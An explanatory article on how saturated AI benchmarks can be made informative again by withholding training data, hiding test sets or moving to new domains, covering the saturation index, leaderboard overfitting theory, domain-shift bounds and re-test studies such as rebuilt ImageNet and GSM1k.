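# Keeping saturated AI benchmarks informative by withholding training data and testing on new domains

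## What benchmark saturation is and what re-basing changes

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers run many systems on the same tasks and track progress by ranking the scores in a public table, the leaderboard. Benchmarks exist for most things people want machines to do, from spotting fake fingerprints to answering graduate-level physics questions, but most are useful only for a limited time. A benchmark saturates when the best systems all score close to the maximum, a point or two apart, and the leaderboard no longer shows which of them is better.

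Saturation matters beyond the rankings because developers and governments use capability scores to decide which AI models need stronger safeguards. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that a benchmark is of little help with that decision when every leading model scores nearly full marks. The usual response is to build a harder benchmark or keep updating the old one. In biometrics and media forensics, some contest organisers have instead stopped handing out training data and tested entrants on material from sources the entrants did not prepare for. This should lower scores, but it may not spread them out enough to make the leaderboard useful again.

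### Data sets, domains and error measures

Developers fit a system to a training set, a collection of examples that usually come with the right answers (labels). They use a second collection, the development set, to choose between versions and adjust settings. The test set, which should overlap with neither, provides the final score. In many contests, the organisers provide the training examples. LivDet, a series of contests for fake-fingerprint detectors, began in 2009 and long worked this way. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2022) reports that each competitor received a set of images, trained a detector on them and sent it in, and the organisers ran it on new images. Labelled examples given to every entrant form a shared training set, which usually comes from the same source as the test.

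That source is called the domain, and it can be a sensor, a hospital, a text genre or the AI model that generated the data. Images from one fingerprint scanner share a resolution and contrast, and a detector can learn these along with the marks of a fake. Cross-domain generalisation means performance on domains that were absent from a system's training data. Fingerprint detectors often generalise poorly. In *LivDet2025*, Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2026) describe a well-documented problem in which performance drops sharply on sensors and kinds of fake that were absent from training.

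Much of the evidence on withheld training data comes from detectors of this sort, so their error measures are worth having straight. A presentation attack is a fake that someone shows to a biometric sensor, such as a silicone fingerprint or a patterned contact lens. The detector gives each sample a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. In LivDet2025 the scores run from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counts as genuine. Mistakes can go in two directions, and the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 has a rate for each:

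APCER = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks

BPCER = genuine samples rejected as attacks / all genuine samples

Neither number means much alone, since a detector that accepts everything has a BPCER of zero and an APCER of 100%. Plain accuracy can also mislead when one class is much larger than the other. If 900 of 1,000 samples are attacks, a detector that rejects everything is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases, is 50%, the same as random guessing. Some papers, including *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), instead report ACER, the average of APCER and BPCER, which equals one minus the balanced accuracy.

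AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The difference between AUC and threshold-based measures matters when the domain changes. If a new scanner lowers every score by 30 points, the ordering and the AUC stay the same, but many genuine fingers now fall below the threshold of 50 and BPCER rises sharply. *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025) guards against this by reporting both kinds of measure, using a threshold set on a development set and kept fixed for other datasets. A paper that reports only AUC may understate how much a change of domain affects the detector in use.

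### Saturation and stagnation

People have used "saturated" loosely, sometimes to mean that systems have reached human level. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tie the word to discriminative power, a benchmark's ability to show real differences between systems above measurement noise. They leave out human scores, partly because good human baselines are hard to get and partly because systems can pass the human level and still differ measurably. They call a benchmark saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the ceiling, the highest level the benchmark allows in practice. If the top systems are indistinguishable but their scores aren't approaching the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

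Stagnation and saturation call for different responses. Stagnation may reflect a weakness that all current systems share, or a noisy test, and it can end without any change to the benchmark. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in a slide deck also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, where scores clustered well below the maximum until a new kind of model spread them out. Saturation proper does not end this way, because the top scores leave no room for improvement.

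A benchmark's ceiling is hard to locate because it is 100% only if every question has a right answer and the grading recognises it. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, many of the tasks that models often fail have checks that reject working solutions. Other tasks have no single right answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the correct output that the input resolves. That share is 1 for a formal proof but lower for creative writing, because the quality of the output depends partly on the reader's taste, which no prompt can fully describe.

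A benchmark may also saturate simply because the task is solved. If the test was a valid measure of some ability and the leading systems all score nearly perfectly, then they have that ability, which Akhtar and colleagues stress is good news rather than a defect of the benchmark. Saturation is a problem when equal scores hide real differences between systems. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* gives direct evidence that this can happen. The study used only items that models had solved correctly, so accuracy could not distinguish them, and had a language model compare pairs of solutions. It used these comparisons to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder items, with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The method was less reliable in mathematics and science, where it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods.

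### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues also give a formula, which they apply to 60 language-model benchmarks. It needs the score of the top system, s₁, the score of the fifth, s₅, and the number of test items, n, with scores written as fractions of 1. The first step is to estimate the noise. A score is an average over a limited number of items, and a different batch of similar items would have given a slightly different average. The standard error is the typical size of that variation:

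SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^0.5 )

The textbook version divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n, which they call the effective test size, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and dividing by n would give the very large ones artificially low saturation values. The drawback of this pragmatic choice is that the formula counts a test of 1,000 items as if it had only about 32.

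The second step combines the noise in the two scores and divides the gap between them by the result. The third turns that ratio into an index between 0 and 1:

SE(gap) = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth systems tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows beyond the noise, S drops quickly towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues label S values of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. Under their separate yes-or-no rule, the top systems count as statistically alike if R is at most 1.96, the usual cut-off for 95% confidence. At that cut-off, S is about 0.02.

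Take a benchmark with 1,000 items on which the best system scores 0.95 and the fifth 0.93. The two variance terms, 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.93 × 0.07, add up to 0.1126. Dividing by 31.6 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.060 for the gap. The gap itself is 0.02, so R is 0.34 and S is 0.89. Now suppose the organisers move the test to a new domain. Two outcomes are worth comparing with the starting point:

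| Case (n = 1,000) | Top score | Fifth score | SE of the gap | R | S | S with plain n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.060 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| New domain, scores spread out | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.112 | 1.78 | 0.04 | near 0 |
| New domain, scores stay together | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.121 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Lower scores alone do not restore a benchmark's ability to distinguish between systems. Scores fall in both new domains, but they fall further in the one where the top five systems score between 0.63 and 0.65. The benchmark looks hard again there and has plenty of headroom, but the scores are too close to show which system is best.

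The table also shows that the index depends heavily on the square root. With plain n, the original benchmark drops from 0.89 to 0.03, from high saturation to low. When Akhtar and colleagues ran this check on their own data, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). Only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label, though most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. In the second row, R is 1.78, so by the yes-or-no rule a gap of 20 points on 1,000 items is still not a reliable difference, whereas with plain n the same gap is ten standard errors wide. The formula also adds the two variances as if the systems had answered different questions. Because they answered the same ones, an item-by-item comparison would usually detect smaller gaps. So the index seems reasonable for ranking benchmarks by saturation but poor for deciding whether one system beats another.

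A bigger limitation is that the formula covers only one of the two conditions in the definition of saturation. It has no term for the ceiling, and the level of the scores enters only through s(1 − s), which shrinks as scores approach 1. The same two-point gap therefore gives a higher index at 0.65 than at 0.95, although the benchmark at 0.65 has more room for improvement. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, but this puts the leading model at the ceiling whatever it scores, so every benchmark meets the second condition. They acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores and that this is better described as stagnation, but the index alone cannot distinguish stagnation from saturation.

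Majumdar compared the index with the best score on each benchmark, using real leaderboards for four types of task. Mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores, so they were saturated in the full sense. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, but all but one of these also had a high index. Majumdar takes this as a sign that the highest achievable score for writing is below full marks. He may be right, but a weakness shared by today's models or an insensitive grading scheme would produce the same results.

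### What re-basing changes

Re-basing means changing a benchmark's rules or data so that scores start again from a lower, more spread-out level. In practice, scores can fall without spreading out, as they do in the table. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and averages many benchmarks into one Intelligence Index, replaced three of the index's older tests. The top score fell from 73 to 50, which created headroom, but The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported a three-way tie at the top between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

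Re-basing has drawbacks even when it works. Old and new scores are no longer on the same scale unless someone links them by running a fixed anchor system on both versions. The new score also measures something different, since a detector can be excellent on a familiar scanner and mediocre on an unfamiliar one. If the new ranking differs from the old, the old one may still be correct for the conditions it tested.

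Organisers have three main ways to re-base a benchmark. Contests often combine them, so people can easily credit one with the effect of another.

Withholding training data means that the organisers supply no shared training set and entrants find their own. LivDet did this for the first time in 2025 and required entrants to declare the datasets they used. Orrù and colleagues write that the aim was to discourage solutions narrowly tuned to the benchmark. A 2025 contest on forged identity cards had one track with a common dataset and another in which, according to Biometric Update's *PAD for ID cards improving gradually*, teams could train on any open data and add private data of their own. Scores are harder to compare without a shared training set, because a difference may reflect only who had the better data rather than the better method.

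If the test set is hidden, entrants never see its items, so they can't memorise them or tune a system to them. Organisers can still supply plenty of training data. In the older LivDet contests, for example, everybody received training images and the organisers tested on new ones. Hidden test items can still be familiar if they come from the same scanner as the training images.

Changing the domain means testing on sources that were absent from the training data. Organisers can do this and still provide a training set from other sources. Withholding training data does not guarantee a new domain, because entrants can get similar data elsewhere. In LivDet2025, the one entrant for contactless fingerprints, which are photographs of a finger, had trained on images from some of the phone models used in the test. The *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025), a contest in detecting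 artificial speech, combined a blind test with sources that the entrants had not seen. Low scores in such a contest could come from the secrecy or from the new sources, and the overall result cannot show which.

Benchmark organisers can hardly withhold training data from today's language models, because developers gather their own, mostly without disclosing it. Organisers can still hide the test items or move to new kinds of task. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of private test sets in its index from 20% to 40% in September 2026 to make the results harder for developers to game. Version 5 followed in October, with 60% of the weight on private tests or hidden answers, and open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) fell further behind the leader. The reported gap widened from 3 points to 12, but the 12-point figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had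 promised to release the weights but had not yet done so. The best models already available to download were 26 points behind. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* attributes the wider gap mainly to the loss of public questions to which developers had tuned their models. That is plausible, but version 5 also put much more weight on long practical tasks, and open-weight models may be worse at those.

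## What learning theory predicts

Some theory supports each of the three ways to re-base a benchmark. It shows what each change can achieve, but it doesn't predict how far scores will drop or guarantee that they will spread out. The theoretical case is weakest for withholding training data.

### Overfitting to a hidden test set

A test score is a fair estimate of performance only if nobody used the test set to build or choose the system. Repeated submissions break this condition even if entrants never see a test item, because entrants keep the changes that raise their score, and some of those changes helped only by luck on these items. This is called adaptive overfitting, where the score on one test set rises but performance on fresh data from the same source does not.

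Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst found attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the test set, and built a classifier in which the 500 strongest voted on the label. It scored over 63% on the test set.

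Few contests let entrants check single attributes against the test data, but Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that overall scores are enough to inflate an entrant's result. Suppose a leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. A random list of answers scores about 50%, give or take 0.8 points. An entrant submits 1,000 such lists, keeps the half that scored above 50%, and takes the majority answer for each item. Each kept list is right on about 50.6% of the items, and the majority vote is right on about 61%. On any other items, the vote is no better than a coin flip. With k submissions and n test items, this inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n). The attack uses no training data, so withholding training data does not prevent it.

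The protection is to reveal less. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, needs one setting, a step size η of perhaps one percentage point, and treats each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's score on the hidden test set.
2. If it beats the entrant's previous best by more than η, publish it, rounded to a multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, show the previous best again.

Most random lists now produce no feedback. An entrant can climb at most about 1/η steps, so few feedback histories are possible, and they can reveal little about the test set. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the published best score is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), however the entrant uses the feedback. If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold, while this bound grows by about a quarter. The guarantee requires each entrant to have only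 one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Dwork and colleagues' own algorithm, Thresholdout, also limits how much information about the test set it releases. It compares a classifier's accuracy on the training and test sets and returns the training figure if the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the test figure with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the noise experiment.

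In practice, adaptive overfitting has usually been mild. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public leaderboard rankings with final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting. The public leaderboard gives feedback during the contest, while the final ranking comes from a separate test set used only once. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is mild because people who react only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. Feldman and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst case is also less severe when each item has many possible answers instead of two.

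Even openly tuning on the test set may do limited damage. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks and chose settings such as the learning rate directly by test score, from 30 candidates per run. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, this gained nothing over tuning on a separate validation set in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods led to the same settings. In 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed as long as every model was tuned the same way.

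Most of this reassurance comes from leaderboards with a single score. Language-model benchmarks often report many, and Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this can require a much larger test set. Every way of weighting the criteria has its own leader, so many more submissions count as an improvement under some weighting, and each of them reveals a little about the test set. The test size needed grows only with log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but it must grow with √k once the number of criteria is itself of the order of log k.

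Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. When the leaderboard published the task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had dominated across the tasks, the attacker ranked first on the reused test data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials. When it published only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The attacks took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than most developers would make. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development leads to the same problem.

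If inflation is usually small, a fresh hidden test from the same source should lower scores only a little, and a benchmark on which systems are truly near-perfect will stay saturated. But a small bias can decide who comes first when the leaders' scores are close. Blum and Hardt studied a Kaggle contest with 200 teams, using separate test data to compare the top submission on the public leaderboard with the next nine. Only two of the nine differed significantly from it. Keeping the test secret prevents the bias but doesn't make such a ranking more precise.

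### What a new domain can do to scores

The standard result on changes of domain comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a classifier h that someone trains in a source domain S and uses in a target domain T, and it limits the error in the target domain:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The version for finite samples adds a term for sampling error. The first term on the right, the source error ε_S(h), is the share of source samples that the classifier gets wrong. On a saturated benchmark, this error is close to zero for all the leading systems.

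The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the source and target domains are with respect to a given family of classifiers, such as all linear ones. Two classifiers from the family may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and the divergence is twice the largest such difference for any pair. The definition doesn't involve the right answers, so unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source samples from target samples. The more accurate this classifier is, the further apart the domains are.

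The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve. Suppose a texture marks silicone fakes on one fingerprint scanner but also appears on genuine fingers on another. A detector that relies only on texture cannot be accurate on both, so λ is large, and good results on the first scanner do not guarantee good results on the second. Estimating λ requires labelled data from the target domain. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that if the joint error is large, a classifier may not transfer even when the divergence is zero.

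The bound does not show which system will do best in the new domain. Suppose two detectors from the same family have source errors of 3% and 5%, half the divergence is 0.20, and the joint error λ is 0.05. Their target errors can be at most 28% and 30%. The bound ranks them in the same order as the old leaderboard because the divergence and λ are the same for both. But these are only upper limits, and the true errors could be 25% for the first detector and 10% for the second. Experiments are needed to find out whether rankings stay the same in a new domain.

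The same mathematics does limit how far apart scores can be. Two detectors with source errors of 3% and 5% disagree on at most 8% of the source samples. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on at most 8% + 20% = 28% of the target samples, so their scores there differ by at most 28 points. If half the divergence were only 0.01, the limit would be 9 points. Systems that agree on the old domain can therefore differ only slightly in score on a new domain that closely resembles it. A distant domain allows larger gaps, but the scores may still fall together, as in the stagnant case in the table above.

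The numbers in these examples are invented, and real ones are often less useful. Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon product reviews. They trained classifiers to recognise positive reviews of one kind of product, then applied them to reviews of clothing. Classifiers trained on more distant kinds of product had higher error rates, as the theory predicts. But for books and DVDs, the divergence term alone was well above one half, so the bound was higher than the error rate of a coin flip. They warn that their plots of the bound are not meant to estimate the true error numerically.

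Organisers also have to decide how far to move the test. Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues (2019), in *How to Host a Data Competition*, point out that items which every entrant gets right, or every entrant gets wrong, waste resources. In a simple statistical model with a single difficulty factor, the best design for learning how success depends on difficulty puts half the items where the chance of success is about 18% and half where it is about 82%. Their own contest asked for software to detect radioactive sources from a moving vehicle. The first simulated data came from one stretch of one street, which would have rewarded detectors for learning that street, so the team rebuilt the simulator to produce more varied streets and cover the whole problem the organisers cared about. A domain chosen only because current systems fail on it might lower scores just as well, but the results would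 be harder to interpret.

### Discounting experience and prior knowledge

The best-known argument for looking at what a system learned from, and not only at its score, comes from Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Developers can "buy" skill at almost any task with enough training data, or by building in knowledge of the task. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that require it to generalise. In symbols, slightly simplified, the intelligence I of a system over a set of tasks is

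I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value of reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, the sequence of examples and feedback that the system gets in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to θ.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty. Imagine having the untrained system and the simplest program that handles every training example perfectly. GD is the share of a full solution that would still be missing.
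- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training, on the same scale as P.

Chollet measures these shares by the length of computer programs. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already has the untrained system needs 900 more bits to produce it, P is 0.1. Suppose two systems with P = 0.1 and GD = 0.5 both reach the required skill, one after receiving 300 bits of relevant information in training and the other after receiving 700. The fraction is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25 for the first and 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.625 for the second. The two would tie on a leaderboard, but the first is twice as intelligent by Chollet's measure.

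This gives a reason to withhold training data, but doing so can also hide E from the organisers. When the training set and the test come from the same source, the simplest program that fits the training examples may also pass the test, and GD is then close to zero. Without the shared training set, passing should take more generalisation. But entrants will train on something else, and only they will know how much it helped. If the organisers cannot find out E, they cannot tell the two systems above apart.

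Chollet argues that a good test should use tasks that neither the system nor its developer knows in advance, and should control the amount of training data so that systems can't raise their scores through extra practice. His benchmark ARC, now known as ARC-AGI, gave everyone the same 400 training tasks and tested systems on 200 new, private tasks. Each task was built around a few worked examples. ARC's design is therefore not a precedent for letting entrants train on whatever data they like.

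The measure is also hard to apply. No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for a task, so every value of P, E or GD is at best an approximation. Chollet accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. Even that may be impossible for today's language models. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, who devised the Ladder with Blum, explains that outsiders don't know what these models trained on, so one may score higher only because it "crammed better for the test". He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. This doesn't measure their earlier experience, but it may reduce the effect of differences in preparation.

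Whether experience should be discounted at all is also open to question. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though he accepts that such efficiency is a sign of it. Many practical decisions depend on the skill itself. A government deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards should care about what the model can do, even if that ability comes only from an enormous amount of practice.

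### Separating the method from the data

Training data and test domain can be chosen independently, which gives four designs. The table shows what one can infer from a difference between two entrants' scores in each design. Any of the four can have a hidden test set.

| | Test from a familiar domain | Test from a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training set, no other data allowed | Which method learns more from these data about their own domain | Which method learns something from these data that carries over to the new domain |
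| No shared training set | Which combination of method and data works better in a domain that entrants could prepare for | Which combination works better in a domain that the organisers believe to be new, though some entrants may have data from it |

The top row applies only if entrants use no other data. Many start from a model that somebody else trained on a large collection of images or text, so their entries also draw on that data. A contest that provides a training set but allows such models belongs somewhere between the rows.

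In the bottom row, the score depends on two things that the contest never varies separately. Write s(A, D_A) for the score of team A's method after training on team A's data. The gap between teams A and B then has two parts:

s(A, D_A) − s(B, D_B) = [ s(A, D_A) − s(B, D_A) ] + [ s(B, D_A) − s(B, D_B) ]

The first bracket compares the two methods on the same data, and the second compares the two datasets under the same method. The contest measures only their sum. Suppose team A scores 82% and team B scores 74%, but B's method would have scored 86% with A's data. The methods then account for −4 points of the gap and the data for +12, so team A wins by 8 points with the worse method. The leaderboard would not show this, because no one measured s(B, D_A).

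A shared training set removes the second bracket, but the resulting comparison holds only for that training set. A method that does best with 1,000 examples may do worse than other methods with a million.

An entrant's training data can easily matter more than its method. Ben-David and colleagues extend their theory to several sources, each with its own divergence from the target and its own joint error. In a contest without shared training data, every entrant therefore has a different bound on its test error, and one whose data resemble the test starts with an advantage. With values close to those in the paper's experiment on reviews, even unlimited source data would not improve the bound once there are about 3,130 labelled examples from the target domain. So an entrant who collects a few thousand samples from the scanner used in the test could beat one with a better method and millions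 of samples from other scanners.

Without a shared training set, entrants differ in their data as well as their methods, so their scores will often spread out more than before. Scores would again separate the top systems, but partly because some teams had more money or better access to data. If all the teams download the same few public datasets, they nearly share a training set, and the extra spread may never appear.

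A researcher deciding which method to build on needs to separate the effect of the method from that of its training data, but an airport buying a fingerprint detector does not, because it is buying the result of both. LivDet2025 required entrants to declare their training datasets, which at least shows how far their data overlapped. Measuring how much of a gap in scores comes from the methods would require retraining them on the same data.

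## Experiments that move the test to new data or a new domain

In theory, a new test could either change how systems rank or only lower their scores. Researchers have tried small changes, building new items with the original method, and larger ones, taking items from a different source.

### The rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs. By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same test photographs for almost ten years, and many suspected that this had inflated the scores. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each benchmark. They divide the difference between a model's old and new error into three parts:

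change in error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the effect of adaptive overfitting to the old test images. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the new images and the old ones. Sampling error is chance variation in which images were chosen, and with 10,000 images it is at most about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence.

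To keep the distribution gap small, the team repeated the original procedures as closely as it could. For CIFAR-10, it drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that supplied the original dataset and matched the keywords within each class. For ImageNet, it took photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Paid online workers then picked out the ones that showed the target class, as they had for the original dataset. The team mixed in some old test images to measure how often workers selected them, then chose 10,000 new images with similar selection rates.

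All the models scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet. A few of them show the pattern:

| Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 6 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
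| CIFAR-10: random features (not a deep network) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

The models' ranking hardly changed, and the weaker models generally fell furthest. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and about 1.1 for ImageNet. Adaptive overfitting should have made the later, better models lose more, because they had benefited from more years of tuning. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drops to a distribution gap, meaning that the new images were slightly harder despite the effort to match them to the originals. They can't exclude a form of overfitting that inflated every model's score equally.

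A further experiment showed that scores depend heavily on which images are chosen. The team built two more ImageNet tests from the same pool of correctly labelled Flickr photographs. The average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2 when the test included only images that at least 70% of the workers had selected. Scores rose by 2.1 points when it used the ten most frequently selected images in each class. The 14-point difference between the easiest and hardest versions is about as large as the range of scores among all the convolutional networks (the standard type of image classifier at the time) that came after AlexNet. An organiser can therefore create a lot of headroom by choosing images that fewer workers selected, without changing the domain or the training data.

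More headroom did not always make the leading models easier to tell apart. On ImageNet, the models ranked first and fourth on the old test both scored 72.2% on the new one, so the change in their order means nothing. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the leader and the sixth-place model nearly doubled, from 1.3 points to 2.5. But the new test had only a fifth as many images, so the gap measured in standard errors, by the textbook formula, shrank from about six to between three and four. With as many images as the old test, it would have been between seven and eight.

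Recht and colleagues also sketch a model of why the order might hold. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, s. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the skill minus the difficulty, through Φ, the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

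In this model, a new test changes μ and σ for all classifiers equally, so it cannot reorder them, but it can change the gaps between them. Suppose every item is equally difficult (σ = 0) and two classifiers score 98% and 97%. If μ rises by 1, they score 85.4% and 81.1%. On 1,000 items, the gap between them grows from 1.4 standard errors to 2.6. A harder test can therefore give more information about systems near the ceiling even if it leaves them in the same order. A test can change the order only if it has items on which systems have different strengths, and this model does not include such items.

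### A rebuilt maths test for language models

A different concern with language models is that their training data may include the test questions. GSM8k is a set of grade-school math word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote a hidden counterpart, GSM1k, with 1,205 new problems, which they describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

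Human annotators wrote the problems without help from language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8k examples and received a target number of solution steps, so that the mix of short and long problems would match GSM8k's. A second annotator then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two disagreed. Finally, the team removed some of the remaining problems so that the sizes of the answers also matched.

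Three checks suggest that GSM1k closely matched GSM8k. People shown four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, 14 other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models that predate GSM8k's publication, and so cannot have trained on it, also did about equally well on both tests.

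Unlike the drops on ImageNet, these depended on who had built the model. Yi-6B-Chat's score fell the most, from 43.7% on the old problems to 35.7% on the new ones. Math-Shepherd, a version of the Mistral model with extra maths training, fell from 82.6% to 75.4%. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, whatever their size. The scores of the strongest models at the time barely changed. GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9%, and GPT-4 rose from 91.1% to 92.3%.

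Of the 63 models in the results, the same seven led both tests, with GPT-4o first each time. Rankings changed more further down, with Math-Shepherd dropping from 12th to 20th and Gemini 1.5 Flash climbing from 16th to 11th. Some of these changes are noise, since a two-point difference between the tests is within sampling error for most models. The new test did reveal that some models had looked better than they were. But it hardly helped to separate the best ones, since the top seven scores stayed within about four points of each other, as before.

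Memorised test questions explain only part of the drops in score. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose. Zhang and colleagues report a value of 0.36, which they call a rank correlation in one place and its square in another. The Llemma models had seen a few GSM8k problems in training and showed little overfitting, whereas Math-Shepherd assigned the GSM8k text a fairly low probability and was among the most overfit. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers had collected training data similar to the benchmark or chosen model versions by their GSM8k scores.

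The ImageNet rankings may have changed less than the language-model rankings because the image classifiers learned from the benchmarks' shared training sets, so none had an advantage from better-matched data. The language-model developers each gathered their own training data. However, the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models on tests that, unlike the two rebuilt ones, changed the domain on purpose. These included satellite images from later years and animal photographs from cameras at new locations. They plotted each model's accuracy in the training domain against its accuracy in the new one, on a scale that stretches the region near 100% (the inverse of Φ). In most cases the models lay close to a single line. The new scores were lower than the old but predictable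 from them, for both modern neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours. Ben-David and colleagues' bound does not predict this regularity, since it only limits how far the two scores can diverge.

Papers usually report the fit as R², the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for. It was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 for the satellite images. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but photographs from another source, it was 0.991.

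These high R² values don't show that the order at the top of a leaderboard will hold. The models ranged from very poor to very good, and a line through that whole range can fit almost perfectly even when the top five change places, as the leaders did on the rebuilt ImageNet test. A high R² does make it unlikely that a new domain of this kind will turn a weak system into a strong one.

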